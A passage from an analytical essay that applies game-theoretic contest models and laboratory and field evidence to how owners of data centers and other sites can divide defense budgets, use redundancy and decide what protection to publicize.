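Suppose the owner of a single target adds a second site, and either site can carry the whole load. The attacker must then destroy both, which reverses the roles in Clark and Konrad's model. The attacker's expected gain falls to zero when there are 1 + W/V sites. If V is $10 million and W is $1 million, that number is 1.1, so two sites are more than enough.

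Under the reversed formulas, the attacker stays out 90 percent of the time. The defender spends $125,000 on each site, and when the attacker strikes, it spends the same amount against each. Each site then falls half the time, and both fall a quarter of the time. The overall chance of losing both is 2.5 percent, and the defender keeps $9.5 million.

With one site, the defender kept about $8.3 million, so the second site is worth about $1.2 million as a defense, before subtracting the cost of building and running it. If that cost is more than $1.2 million, the defender needs another reason to build the site, such as the work it can do when nobody is attacking.

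Redundancy also makes deterrence cheaper. An owner with one site must visibly spend $1 million to deter this attacker. With two sites, spending $125,000 on each is enough, because the attacker then cannot expect to gain from any attack. The second site saves the owner only $750,000, because visible protection had already made the single site fairly cheap to defend.

Two sites may not be enough against an attacker with more at stake than the defender. If W is $30 million and V is still $10 million, a single site survives 25 percent of the time, and at least one of two sites survives 44 percent of the time. The owner needs four sites to reduce the attacker's expected gain to zero, and even then the attacker destroys all four 32 percent of the time.

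### When the bigger spender always wins

Under the lottery rule, the attacker strikes every link of a weakest-link system, even though one success is enough. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) prove in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that under the auction rule, the attacker strikes at most one link, chosen at random.

In the example with five links, the attacker doesn't attack half the time. Otherwise it attacks one link, spending a random sum between zero and $1 million. The defender spends a random sum from the same range on every link, for an average total of $2.5 million. The system survives 75 percent of the time, and the defender keeps $5 million on average. In general the defender keeps V − *n*W, which in this example reaches zero at 10 links, close to the limit of 11 under the lottery rule.

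The attacker strikes only one link because of how the defender randomizes. In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, the defender draws a random sum and spends that same sum on every link. If the attacker's largest strike fails, a smaller strike elsewhere would fail too and only add to the cost. Other equilibria exist, but the attacker never strikes more than one link in any of them. Under the lottery rule, by contrast, each link gives the attacker a separate chance of success, and the first dollars spent against a link raise the chance of a breach the most. The attacker therefore spreads its money across links, although in laboratory tests many attackers strike only one target under the lottery rule too.

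An owner can apply this to guards and monitoring by raising the alert level at every entrance on the same unpredictable days. Moving a fixed number of guards between entrances would instead leave some entrances weak while others were strong, and an attacker might gain by trying several.

### Systems that combine links and substitutes

Kovenock and Roberson's 2017 model allows any combination of weakest-link and best-shot groups, provided that the loss of one group brings down the whole system. They measure the defender's exposure by counting 1 for each link and 1/*m* for each group of *m* substitutes, meaning parts that can replace each other. If V is at least W times the exposure, the defender keeps

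V − W × exposure.

The paper illustrates the model with a system of five groups in a row. Three groups contain two links each, and two contain five substitutes each. The system has 16 targets, but its exposure is only 6 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 6.4. With V at $10 million and W at $1 million, the defender keeps $3.6 million. If all 16 targets were links, it would keep nothing.

The formulas also give the probability of each attack. In this example, the attacker makes no attack 36 percent of the time, strikes each pair of links 20 percent of the time, and strikes each group of substitutes 2 percent of the time. To defeat a group of substitutes, the attacker must strike all five, while the defender protects at most one of them, again chosen at random.

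The second backup for a link is worth much less than the first. The first reduces exposure from 1 to 1/2, which is worth $500,000 to the defender when W is $1 million. The second reduces it to 1/3 and is worth about $170,000. These figures do not depend on V, as long as V is large enough for the formula to hold. If backups cost about the same, an owner with many links should therefore usually give every link one backup before giving any link a second.

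The model can also compare two common engineering options, duplicating every part of a site and building a complete second site. Suppose a site has five links. If the owner adds a backup for each, the exposure falls from 5 to 2.5 and the owner keeps $7.5 million. If the owner instead builds a second site with five links of its own, the two chains form a best-shot system. Kovenock and Roberson's results also cover this case, with the roles of attacker and defender swapped, and the owner again keeps $7.5 million.

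The answer is different for accidents. If each part independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, the site with duplicated parts has a 95 percent chance of working, but the chance that at least one of the two complete sites works is only 83 percent. Duplicated parts do better because accidents are scattered, and two complete sites both fail if each loses a different part. An attacker who chooses its targets removes this advantage, at least under the auction rule. The tie also assumes that one attack cannot destroy both a part and its backup. That may not hold for two transformers in the same yard, but it probably does for two distant sites.

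### Separate defenders who each guard a link

So far one owner has paid for every link, but the links often belong to different organizations, such as a data center company, its electricity supplier and its network provider. In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, each member of a defending group chooses its own spending, and only the smallest sum counts. The attackers are also a group, but only their largest effort counts. A single contest under the lottery rule then decides the outcome for everyone.

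In equilibrium all the defenders spend the same amount, because spending more than the others would achieve nothing. Only one attacker is active, and the others free-ride on its effort. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that the active attacker may have as little as a quarter of the highest stake, while rivals with more at stake do nothing. An owner who watches only the most obvious rival could therefore miss the one that attacks.

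The model has many equilibria, and some are much worse for the defenders than others. Suppose five defenders each have $10 million at stake and the active attacker has $1 million at stake. Any common level of spending up to about $830,000 each can be an equilibrium. The system survives 91 percent of the time if each defender spends that much, and 50 percent if each spends $250,000. All five would prefer the higher level, but none gains by moving to it alone. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that only the highest level remains stable if the defenders can agree to change their spending together.

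The survival rate of 91 percent is higher than the earlier 62 percent for one owner of five links because a single draw decides this contest, while the attacker in Clark and Konrad's model gets a separate draw at each link. Chowdhury and Topolyan's version is better suited to a shared standard of protection, which an attacker tests once, than to five different barriers.

Unequal stakes cause a more serious problem, because the defender with the least to lose limits how much everyone will spend. If one of the five has only $500,000 at stake, none of them will spend more than about $110,000, and the system survives at most 33 percent of the time. An electricity supplier could easily be in this position if it stood to lose one customer while the data center stood to lose months of work. The data center company should then consider paying for the supplier's protection itself.

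Varian reaches a similar conclusion for groups with no attacker. In a weakest-link system, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is, so a link that is unusually expensive to protect lowers reliability as much as an owner who does not care. Larger groups are more likely to include a member with a very low ratio, so their systems tend to be less reliable.

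Hirshleifer is more optimistic about weakest-link systems. He found that people underprovide a public good much less under the weakest-link rule than under the usual summation rule, and underprovide it more under the best-shot rule. The two views are compatible. When members are alike, nobody can rely on the others to make up for a weak link, so each has good reason to do its part. Varian finds that identical members choose the level of effort that is best for the group if they settle on the best equilibrium. Under the best-shot rule, one member's effort is enough, so each can wait for another to act. Companies may fail to build a shared backup site even if all of them would benefit from it.

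Varian also describes two ways to reach the best equilibrium. If the members choose in turn and can see earlier choices, this equilibrium is the only outcome. A court can also set a standard of care and, if the system fails, make any member who fell short pay the others' losses. Both methods are harder to apply when the members know little about each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient in that case.

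### Sorting the parts of a system

To use these results, the analyst has to decide which parts of a system are links and which are substitutes. Equipment lists are a poor guide, because two identical machines may be substitutes at one site and links at another. Instead, the following procedure works from what the owner would lose.

1. Define failure. "The site stops work for more than a week" is precise enough, and V should be the loss from that event. A part can be a link for an outage of one hour and irrelevant for an outage of one week, if the owner can replace it in a day.
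2. Imagine losing each part alone. If the system fails, the part is a link.
3. Take the remaining parts and look for groups whose joint loss would cause failure. If any one member of a group can do the whole job, the members are substitutes. If the job needs some but not all of them, the group falls between the two types, and the choice between protection and spare capacity has to deal with it separately.
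4. Draw the system as a route from one side of a page to the other, with links in a row and substitutes side by side. The system should work as long as one unbroken path remains. Kovenock and Roberson use a drawing of this kind for their example with 16 targets.
5. Look for anything that the substitutes share, such as a fuel tank, a cable duct, an administrator's password or a software update. Whatever would disable all of them at once is a link in its own right.
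6. Count 1 for each link and 1/*m* for each group of *m* substitutes, multiply the total by W, and compare the result with V.

Suppose a site has one substation, one control system, two cooling plants that can each handle all the heat, and three network routes that can each carry all the traffic. Its exposure is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 2.8. With V at $10 million and W at $1 million, the owner keeps about $7.2 million under the auction rule.

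An engineer then discovers that both cooling plants draw on the same water main. The main is a link, so the exposure rises to about 3.8 and the owner keeps $1 million less. A second, separate main would recover half of that loss. The analyst should repeat the analysis whenever the load grows or equipment is out of service, because each cooling plant becomes a link when the other cannot carry the load alone.

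## How to divide a defense budget among sites

If a company's sites work independently, an attacker who destroys one leaves the rest running. The company may do better to protect some sites heavily and others not at all, unlike the owner of a weakest-link system, who has to protect every link. The best division of the budget depends largely on whether the attacker can see how the sites are protected before choosing a target.

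### The Colonel Blotto game

The French mathematician Émile Borel published an early model of this problem, the Colonel Blotto game, in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. The side with more troops on a battlefield wins it, and each commander tries to win as many battlefields as possible. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) describes troops in Borel's version as "use it or lose it" because a commander gains nothing by holding some back.

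Any fixed division has a weakness. Suppose an owner with 12 guards puts four at each of three equal sites. An attacker with 12 people can send five to each of two sites and two to the third, winning two of the three. The owner could win two sites against that attack by moving to six, six and none, but the attacker could then win two by sending seven, none and five. One side can always gain by changing its division, so the equilibrium has to be in mixed strategies, where each side chooses its division at random.

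Brian Roberson solved the game in 2006 for sides with unequal budgets. Let D be the defender's total budget, A the attacker's smaller budget, and *n* the number of equal sites. If A is at least 2D/*n*, the defender spends a random amount on each site, with every amount between zero and 2D/*n* equally likely. The attacker ignores each site with probability 1 − A/D and otherwise picks an amount the same way the defender does. On average, the attacker wins a share A/(2D) of the sites. Each side's amounts must still add up to its budget every time, and Roberson showed how to draw them so that they do.

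Suppose the defender has $10 million for five sites and the attacker has $6 million. The defender spends an average of $2 million per site, but the amount at any one site varies between zero and $4 million. The attacker ignores each site 40 percent of the time and wins one and a half sites on average. If the attacker has only $3 million, it has to concentrate its money more, so it ignores each site 60 percent of the time and wins two-thirds of a site on average. With less than $2 million, it could not win any site, because the defender could spend more than the attacker's entire budget at every site.

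Companies can usually spend leftover security money on something else, and Roberson and Kvasov solve the contest for this case too. With the earlier budgets of $10 million and $6 million, both sides still spend everything if each site is worth $10 million to both. If each is worth $5 million, the defender holds back about $1.3 million. If each is worth $2 million, both sides spend $5 million on average, which is half the total value of the sites, and neither expects a net gain.

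### When the attacker sees the defense first

The Blotto game suits patrols better than walls, because the owner has to build walls before the attacker chooses a target. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, finds that a defender who has to move first no longer needs to randomize and should divide the budget so that the attacker's best option is as poor as possible.

Suppose the attacker will strike one of three sites and wants to do as much damage as possible. If the owner spends nothing on defense, the expected loss from an attack is $50 million at the large site, $30 million at the medium site and $20 million at the small one. Each unit of spending on a site cuts its expected loss by $1 million. The attacker will strike wherever the expected loss is highest, so the owner should spend there first.

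The first 20 units therefore all go to the large site, which lowers its expected loss to $30 million, the same as the middle site's. After that, the owner has to reduce the expected loss at both sites equally, because the attacker would choose whichever site had the higher one. With a budget of 26 units, the large site gets 23 and the middle site gets 3, and the expected loss at each is $27 million. The small site gets nothing because its expected loss is still lower, at $20 million.

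If the owner had instead divided the 26 units in proportion to the sites' values, the large site would have received only 13, and the attacker would have struck it, causing an expected loss of $37 million. An equal division would have raised the expected loss to about $41 million. The table shows the best division for other budgets, with expected losses in millions of dollars.

| Budget (units) | Large site | Middle site | Small site | Cut in the highest loss from one more unit |
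|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 26 | 27 | 27 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1/3 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1/3 |

The last column also helps the owner set the total budget. The first 20 units each save $1 million, the next 20 each save $500,000, and any after that each save about $333,000. If a unit costs $400,000, the owner should stop at 40 units, or $16 million, and leave the small site unprotected even though the owner could afford to protect it.

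*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* applies the same principle to national budgets. Its models find the investments that minimize the largest expected damage, assuming that terrorists will notice any defense big enough to protect a whole country.

Some attackers may ignore the defense. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government that has to allow for both these attackers and ones who respond to the defense. In the example, leveling the losses doesn't raise the owner's expected loss if the attacker picks a site at random, because the three expected losses add up to $74 million, an average of about $25 million, however the owner divides the 26 units. If a unit bought more protection at one site than at another, the owner would have to weigh the two kinds of attacker against each other.

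*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as border defense or intelligence. This spending becomes more attractive as the owner equalizes the losses at more sites, because ordinary protection must then be split among them. Once the losses at all three sites are equal, a unit of ordinary protection lowers the highest loss by only a third of $1 million, so a unit of intelligence is a better buy if it lowers the loss at every site by more than that.

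Powell treats partly natural threats as a separate case, such as disease outbreaks, which terrorists may or may not have caused. Fire and power failure are similar threats for a data center owner. Sprinklers at the small site can be worth buying even if no attacker would go there.

### When the attacker wants something else

The attacker may rank the sites differently from the owner. Suppose the small site is a famous headquarters, so destroying it is worth $50 million to the attacker, while destroying the middle site is worth $30 million and the large site $20 million. An attack on an unprotected site always succeeds, and each unit of spending now cuts the attacker's expected gain at a site by $1 million.

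An owner who levels its own losses, as before, leaves the headquarters unprotected. The attacker destroys it, and the owner loses $20 million. By Powell's rule, the owner should instead level the attacker's gains by putting 23 units at the headquarters and 3 at the middle site. The site that matters most to the owner gets none, because the attacker has little interest in it. The attacker can then expect to gain $27 million from striking either protected site. In equilibrium it strikes the headquarters, where the attack succeeds 54 percent of the time and the owner's expected loss is about $11 million. If the attacker were inclined to strike the middle site, the owner could make the headquarters the better target by moving a tiny amount of protection from it to the middle site.

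Defenders rarely know exactly how much an attacker values each site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) assumes that the attacker knows these values and sees the defense, while the defender can only assign probabilities to the values. An earlier draft report with the same title (Bier, 2005) criticizes models in which the best defense puts all the money on one or a few targets. A defender who may be wrong about the attacker's aims has good reason to spread the budget across more sites.

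### Why a site can be too secure

A defender can hedge without protecting every site. Bier and colleagues find that a defender may prefer to leave a site more vulnerable even if extra protection there is free. To see why, suppose an owner would lose $80 million from a successful attack on its main site and $10 million from one on a minor site. Attacks on the main site succeed 30 percent of the time, and the owner cannot lower that rate. The owner does not know which site the attacker prefers, so it assumes that the attacker's value for each is equally likely to be anything from zero up to the same maximum. The table follows from these assumptions.

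| Chance that an attack on the minor site succeeds | Chance that the attacker picks the main site | Owner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | $12.1 million |
| 60% | 25% | $10.5 million |
| 30% | 50% | $13.5 million |
| 10% | 83% | $20.2 million |

Some protection at the minor site helps, but cutting the attacker's chance of success there from 60 to 10 percent nearly doubles the owner's expected loss, because it deflects attacks to the main site. The best level of protection reduces the expected loss by only $1.6 million, so the owner should leave the minor site unprotected if reaching that level costs more. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* lists protection, deterrence, and deflection to less important targets among the aims of defense. Bier remarks that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defensive strategy is working.

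Bier's main example is US homeland security spending in the early 2000s. A formula guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of the money for terrorism preparedness grants, and critics complained that Wyoming received more per person than New York. A separate program for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. She argues that such spending can be worse than wasteful, since it may push attackers toward targets where they would do more damage.

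An owner with many similar sites may do best to protect none of them. Suppose an attacker will strike one site at random, a successful attack causes a loss of $10 million, and guards reduce the chance of success from 100% to 50%. Guarding every site then saves $5 million on average, however many sites there are. If guards cost $100,000 per site, guarding them all is worthwhile only if there are fewer than 50. Bier concludes that such a defender should either concentrate on a few especially attractive targets or make attacks less attractive in general, for example through better intelligence or the threat of retaliation.

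Raising the attacker's costs can make protection more or less valuable. When attacks cost little, a somewhat higher cost makes protection more useful, because the two together may deter the attacker. Protection becomes less useful if the cost rises further when attacks are already too costly to be likely. As an example, Bier notes that countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

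### What to publish and what to hide

Bier and colleagues find that a defender does better to publicize how it divides its budget. In their model, announcing the division it would have chosen in secret leaves the defender no worse off, and it may do better by choosing a division that steers the attacker toward a less damaging target. The argument assumes that the defender has divided its budget well, since one that has protected the wrong sites may prefer to hide the mistake.

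Secrecy is more useful when protection cannot be divided into small amounts. Bier's example is air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some passenger flights. A marshal can protect only one flight at a time, so it helps if terrorists do not know which flights have one.

Suppose the owner of the three sites in the earlier example has a single guard team, which stops any attack on the site where it is posted, and an attack anywhere else succeeds. If the team always stays at the large site, the attacker goes to the middle site and the owner loses $30 million. If the owner instead picks a site at random each night, choosing the large site 61.3 percent of the time, the middle site 35.5 percent and the small site 3.2 percent, the expected loss is about $19 million wherever the attacker goes. The owner could even publish these odds, as long as it kept the roster secret. Iqbal, Chappell and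 Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derive general formulas for a defender who commits to such odds and an attacker who responds to them.

Protecting a site can also reveal that it is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who does not. Suppose two substations look identical, but one has a faulty control system. Extra guards there would reduce the damage from an attack but might also show the attacker which substation to choose. Powell finds that the defender should generally divide its money as if it did not know about the weakness, unless an extra dollar does more good at the weak site than at the strong one. In that case, the defender may do better to protect the weak site, even though the attacker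 will notice.

Bier gives other reasons for secrecy. An attacker who does not know what is valuable may infer it from what the owner guards. Owners can exploit this with honeypots, decoy computers that appear to hold something valuable. Some hackers also take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, so a famous defense helps attract them.

An owner should usually advertise permanent defenses at its most valuable sites, and perhaps its use of random patrols. It should hide guard rosters, known weaknesses and the location of any decoys.

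### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested several of these models in laboratories, mostly with students. Kovenock and colleagues recruited 96 undergraduates at Purdue University to play the weakest-link game with four targets. Half played under the lottery rule and half under the auction rule. The defender received 200 tokens for holding all four targets, and the attacker received either 40 or 80 tokens for winning at least one.

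Each student played 20 rounds with each prize, half as attacker and half as defender, against a randomly chosen opponent each time. The instructions called the targets "boxes" and did not mention attack or defense. The experimenters paid each student $20 for taking part, plus their earnings from four randomly chosen rounds at 26 tokens to the dollar. The average payment was $25.

In theory, attackers should strike all four targets equally under the lottery rule and at most one under the auction rule. The table shows what they did.

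| Rule | Attacker's prize | No target | One target | Two or three targets | All four targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 10% | 44% | 22% | 24% |
| Lottery | 80 | 5% | 46% | 17% | 32% |
| Auction | 40 | 28% | 61% | 5% | 6% |
| Auction | 80 | 11% | 70% | 7% | 12% |

Under the auction rule, attackers struck at most one target in 89 percent of rounds with the smaller prize and 81 percent with the larger one, close to the prediction. Under the lottery rule, they did so in 54 and 51 percent of rounds, although theory predicts that they never would. In the 2010 version of the paper, Kovenock and colleagues report over 80 percent for the auction rule and almost 45 percent for the lottery rule, but the lottery figure leaves out rounds with no attack.

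Kovenock and colleagues suggest that the students followed a simple rule of thumb, concentrating on one target because one success was enough to win. How much this reduced their earnings is less clear. With the smaller prize, attackers who struck one target earned an average of 3.8 tokens, compared with 6.7 for those who struck all four, when attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount are excluded. With those big spenders included, the averages are 2.8 and 3.1, and with the larger prize the single-target attackers did very slightly better.

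Defenders followed the theory more closely in deciding whether to fight. Under the lottery rule with the larger attacker's prize, the theory predicts that they protect all four targets 83 percent of the time and none otherwise. They protected all four in 84 percent of rounds and none in 12 percent. But they often spent quite different amounts from one round to the next, although the theory predicts the same amount every time they fight.

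Under the lottery rule, attackers and defenders also spent 21 to 47 percent more than predicted. Doubling the attacker's prize should have led defenders to cut their spending from 16.1 to 13.1 tokens per target, but they spent about 19 either way. With the larger prize, defenders lost an average of 14 tokens per round, although they could have broken even by spending nothing. Under the auction rule, overspending was at most about 22 percent, and defenders did spend less when the prize rose.

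Experiments on the Blotto game itself have supported the theory somewhat better. Kovenock and colleagues cite an earlier study that found support for all the major predictions of Borel's version. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) examines another version used in experiments. Standard refinements of equilibrium leave too many possible strategies for a clear prediction in that version, but simulated players who adapt over many rounds end up behaving much like the people in the experiments.

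*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) studied a "game of siege", a weakest-link contest in which the attacks come one after another. In theory, the defender should either give up immediately or have the same incentive to fight in every battle. As predicted, defenders survived more often when they had more at stake and fewer battles to win. But they chose to fight more often than predicted, and both sides fought harder as the end approached.

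*In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2016) reports 92 contests between groups of three, with 276 participants. Each person decided how much of their money to contribute to their group's attack or defense. If the attackers contributed more in total, they took whatever the defenders had left. Defenders coordinated better and survived about 70 percent of the attacks. Attackers succeeded about twice as often when group members chose in turn instead of all at once, so poor coordination seems to explain part of their low success rate.

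### What student experiments can show about states and firms

These experiments are better evidence about the direction of people's responses than about the amounts a state or company would spend. In the Purdue experiment, a larger prize led attackers to spend more and win more often under both rules. That result is the most likely to apply to real rivals, since it requires only that people try harder when they have more to gain.

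The amounts are much less likely to carry over. The students' payments ranged from $11 to $36, so a bad decision cost them a few dollars. They knew both sides' stakes and the exact rule for winning, which the owner of a data center has to guess. They also had 20 rounds in each role to learn from their mistakes, while a government may face only one such contest in a generation. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of students, because students in the same session played against each other, so their choices were not independent, and each rule had only four sessions.

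States and large companies can hire analysts, who might notice that four small attacks can be better than one large one. This could make them follow the theory more closely than the students did, although rivalry between departments could have the opposite effect. Until someone studies this, an owner should prepare for both a single concentrated attack and several smaller ones. It should also test its budget against an attacker who spends 50 percent more than the model predicts, since attackers in the Purdue experiment overspent by up to 47 percent.

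## When several owners could be the target

If an attack moves from one of an owner's sites to another, the same owner still bears the loss. When the sites belong to different owners, each can gain by using protection to divert the attack to a neighbor, and together they may spend more on protection than they would have agreed to. But if a breach at one owner can spread to the others, each owner tends to spend too little, because part of the benefit of its protection goes to its neighbors.

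### Two owners and one attacker

Suppose two companies each own one site, and losing a site costs its owner 100. Protecting a site costs 30. A single attacker will attack the less protected site, or pick one at random if protection is equal. An attack always succeeds against an unprotected site and succeeds 80 percent of the time against a protected one. The table shows an owner's spending plus expected loss.

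| | Other owner protects | Other owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Owner protects | 70 | 30 |
| Owner does not | 100 | 50 |

Each owner pays less by protecting, whatever the other does, so both protect and pay 70 each. If neither protected, each would pay 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

The owners overspend because the protection is weak. When both buy it, each owner's expected loss falls by only 10, so it is worth no more than 10 to each of them. But either would pay up to 50 to avoid being the easier target. If protection instead cut the attacker's chance of success to 20 percent, each owner's expected loss would fall by 40, and both would be right to spend 30.

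With ten owners, nobody has a reason to protect first, because each expects to lose only 10. But if an insurer requires seven of them to protect, the other three expect to lose 33 each and will protect too. Each of the ten then pays 38 instead of 10.

### Visible and hidden protection

The example assumes exactly one attack, whatever the owners do. In practice, widespread protection may also persuade some attackers to give up, which benefits everyone. According to Shavell, Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, had already discussed how one victim's reasons to prevent crime can differ from those of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, adds thieves who choose how much effort to put into stealing, and separates three effects of a precaution:

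- Theft reduction: a thief who gets in takes less.
- Diversion: a thief who sees the precaution goes to another house. This is deflection under another name.
- Deterrence: when everyone takes precautions, theft pays less and thieves do less of it.

Let *x* be a household's spending on precautions, *s*(*x*) the amount a thief takes from it, and *p* the chance that a thief enters. If precautions are hidden, one household's choice does not affect *p*, so it stops spending where

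−*p*·*s*′(*x*) = 1,

meaning that the last dollar reduces the expected theft by one dollar. If thieves can see the precautions, the household also lowers its own chance of a visit, and it stops where

−*p*₁·*s*(*x*) − *p*·*s*′(*x*) = 1.

Here *p*₁ is the change in that chance when only one household adds a dollar of precautions. If the households decided together, they would replace *p*₁ with *p*′, the change when every household adds a dollar.

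Shavell concludes that households always spend less on hidden precautions than they would if they chose together, because each ignores deterrence. They may spend too much or too little on visible ones, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is stronger. Diversion weakens if thieves judge precautions poorly and grows without limit as their judgment becomes perfect. The two-site example is an extreme case because the attacker sees everything and cannot be deterred.

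Owners also have a reason to make hidden precautions visible. Shavell's example is a car alarm's window sticker, which deters thieves only if drivers without the alarm cannot get the sticker. A published security certificate could have the same effect for a data center, and part of its value to the owner would come from diverting attacks to sites without one.

Shavell's measure of social cost leaves out the stolen goods because theft moves property from one person to another without destroying it. His socially best level of precautions is therefore lower than the level victims would choose together. Sabotage does destroy value, so the owners' joint total is a better standard for it. That total is still too low if the public also suffers when a site fails.

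*“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that deflection can benefit society, because people whom crime harms more tend to take more precautions. Suppose one of the two sites is worth only 20. If neither owner protects, they expect to lose 60 in total. If the owner of the larger site spends 30, the attack moves to the smaller site and the total cost falls to 50. The owner of the smaller site will not respond, since 30 is more than it could lose. But it is the only one left worse off by the change, and might fairly ask for compensation.

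### When a breach spreads

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study the opposite problem, starting with airlines. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that came from Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

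Suppose each of two owners faces a 20 percent chance of a direct breach unless it buys protection. An unprotected owner also exposes its neighbor to a 20 percent chance of a breach, which the neighbor's own protection cannot stop. An owner's first breach costs it 100, and a second does no further damage. Protection is worth 20 to an owner whose neighbor is protected, but only 16 if the neighbor is unprotected, because a fifth of the time a breach through the neighbor would cause the same loss anyway. The next table shows each owner's spending plus expected loss when protection costs 18.

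| | Other owner protects | Other owner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Owner protects | 18 | 38 |
| Owner does not | 20 | 36 |

Each owner now does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria. Either both protect and pay 18 each, or neither protects and each pays 36. In the second case, each would protect if it could count on the other to do so. If protection cost between 20 and 36, however, each would prefer to remain unprotected whatever the other did, even though both would be better off if both protected.

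In larger groups, the value of protection depends on whether the threat can copy itself. A bomb explodes only once, so with ten airlines and the same risks, protection is still worth about 16 to an airline when no other has it. A computer virus can spread from every unprotected machine to every other. In Kunreuther and Heal's model of a network, protection is worth 20 × 0.8^*m* to an owner with *m* unprotected neighbors. Its value is less than 3 with nine such neighbors and approaches zero as their number grows.

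Suppose protection in this network costs 10. None of the ten owners will buy it alone, and each expects to lose about 89. If six commit to protecting, each of the other four has only three unprotected neighbors, so protection is worth slightly more than 10 to them and they buy it too. Heal and Kunreuther, in a later paper also called *Interdependent Security*, show that the smallest group whose commitment leads everyone else to protect is also the cheapest.

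Cutting connections can also lead every owner to buy protection. If only two neighbors can infect each owner, protection is worth at least 12.8, so everyone buys it without coordination.

*Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) models a planner who chooses a network's connections and defenses before an attacker chooses where to strike. A successful attack can spread along the connections. In a wide range of cases, the best design is a star, in which every other member connects only to a central hub and the planner spends the whole defense budget on the hub. An attack that captures an outer member then has to get through the hub to reach anyone else. Separate owners may not follow this plan, because the hub's owner would pay for protection that mostly benefits the others.

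### Telling the two cases apart

An analyst can decide which case applies by imagining that one owner increases its protection and asking whether the other owners' expected losses go up or down. If they go up, owners acting alone will tend to spend too much. If they go down, owners will tend to spend too little. The answer depends on three facts:

- Where the attacker goes next. If it can see the protection and would accept another owner's site instead, the others' losses go up.
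- What a successful attacker can reach. If a breach gives access to other owners through shared software, passwords or equipment, protection brings the others' losses down.
- Whether the attacker stops. If protection leads to an arrest, uses up scarce attackers or makes the whole campaign unprofitable, the others' losses also go down.

Some cases combine these effects. In the first example, suppose a successful attack on either site also disables the other half the time. An owner who protects alone diverts the attack to the other site, but its own site is still disabled half the time. Protection and expected damage together cost this owner 80, compared with 75 if neither owner protects, so it no longer has a reason to protect first.

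### What car thieves and hijackers did

Some of the best evidence on hidden protection comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter that owners hide in their cars. After a theft, police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. A thief cannot tell which cars have one, so installing one in a car does not make that car less likely to be stolen.

Ayres and Levitt (1998) found in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that auto theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, with no appreciable change in other crimes. In central cities, every three LoJack devices prevented about one theft a year, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). In high-crime areas, the social benefit of an additional device was fifteen times its cost, but the car owners who installed it received less than 10 percent of that benefit. In Shavell's model, owners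 buy too few such devices.

Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, attribute LoJack's large effect to the small number of professional thieves who each steal many cars. A thief who steals 100 cars a year has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one with LoJack, even if only 2 percent of cars have it. The device can then lead police to the thief or to a workshop that strips stolen cars for parts.

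Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the same device under conditions closer to visible protection. Ford installed LoJack in certain new models in some Mexican states but not others, and the list of models was public, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*. Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent. But thefts of the same models rose in states without the system, offsetting 18 percent of the reduction.

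Deflection was therefore partial. For every 100 thefts that the protected owners avoided, owners elsewhere suffered 18 more, and 82 did not happen. Had the owners made the decision themselves, they would have bought too much protection only if its cost per theft they avoided was between 82 and 100 percent of the loss from a theft.

Other studies suggest that deflection is usually partial. Cook and MacDonald cite a review of 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder at particular places. Crime was about as likely to fall in nearby areas as to move there, and when it did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction at the protected place.

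Car thieves want money and can give up when theft stops paying. A state determined to delay a competitor may be more persistent, so the Mexican figure could understate how much sabotage would shift to other targets. Terrorists are probably a closer comparison to such a state than car thieves are.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. After US airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Stronger defenses at embassies reduced hostage-takings in buildings but increased assassinations in the long run. The terrorists changed their methods as well as their targets. It is hard to tell how much of the fall in hijackings the detectors caused, because the United States and Cuba also agreed in 1973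 to prosecute or return hijackers.

### Which AI companies become softer targets

If the leading AI developers harden their sites, the next target depends on what the rival wants. A rival that wants to slow a country's AI industry, or to cause visible disruption, can choose among many companies. Attacks would then tend to move to smaller developers and to cloud hosts, which rent out computing power.

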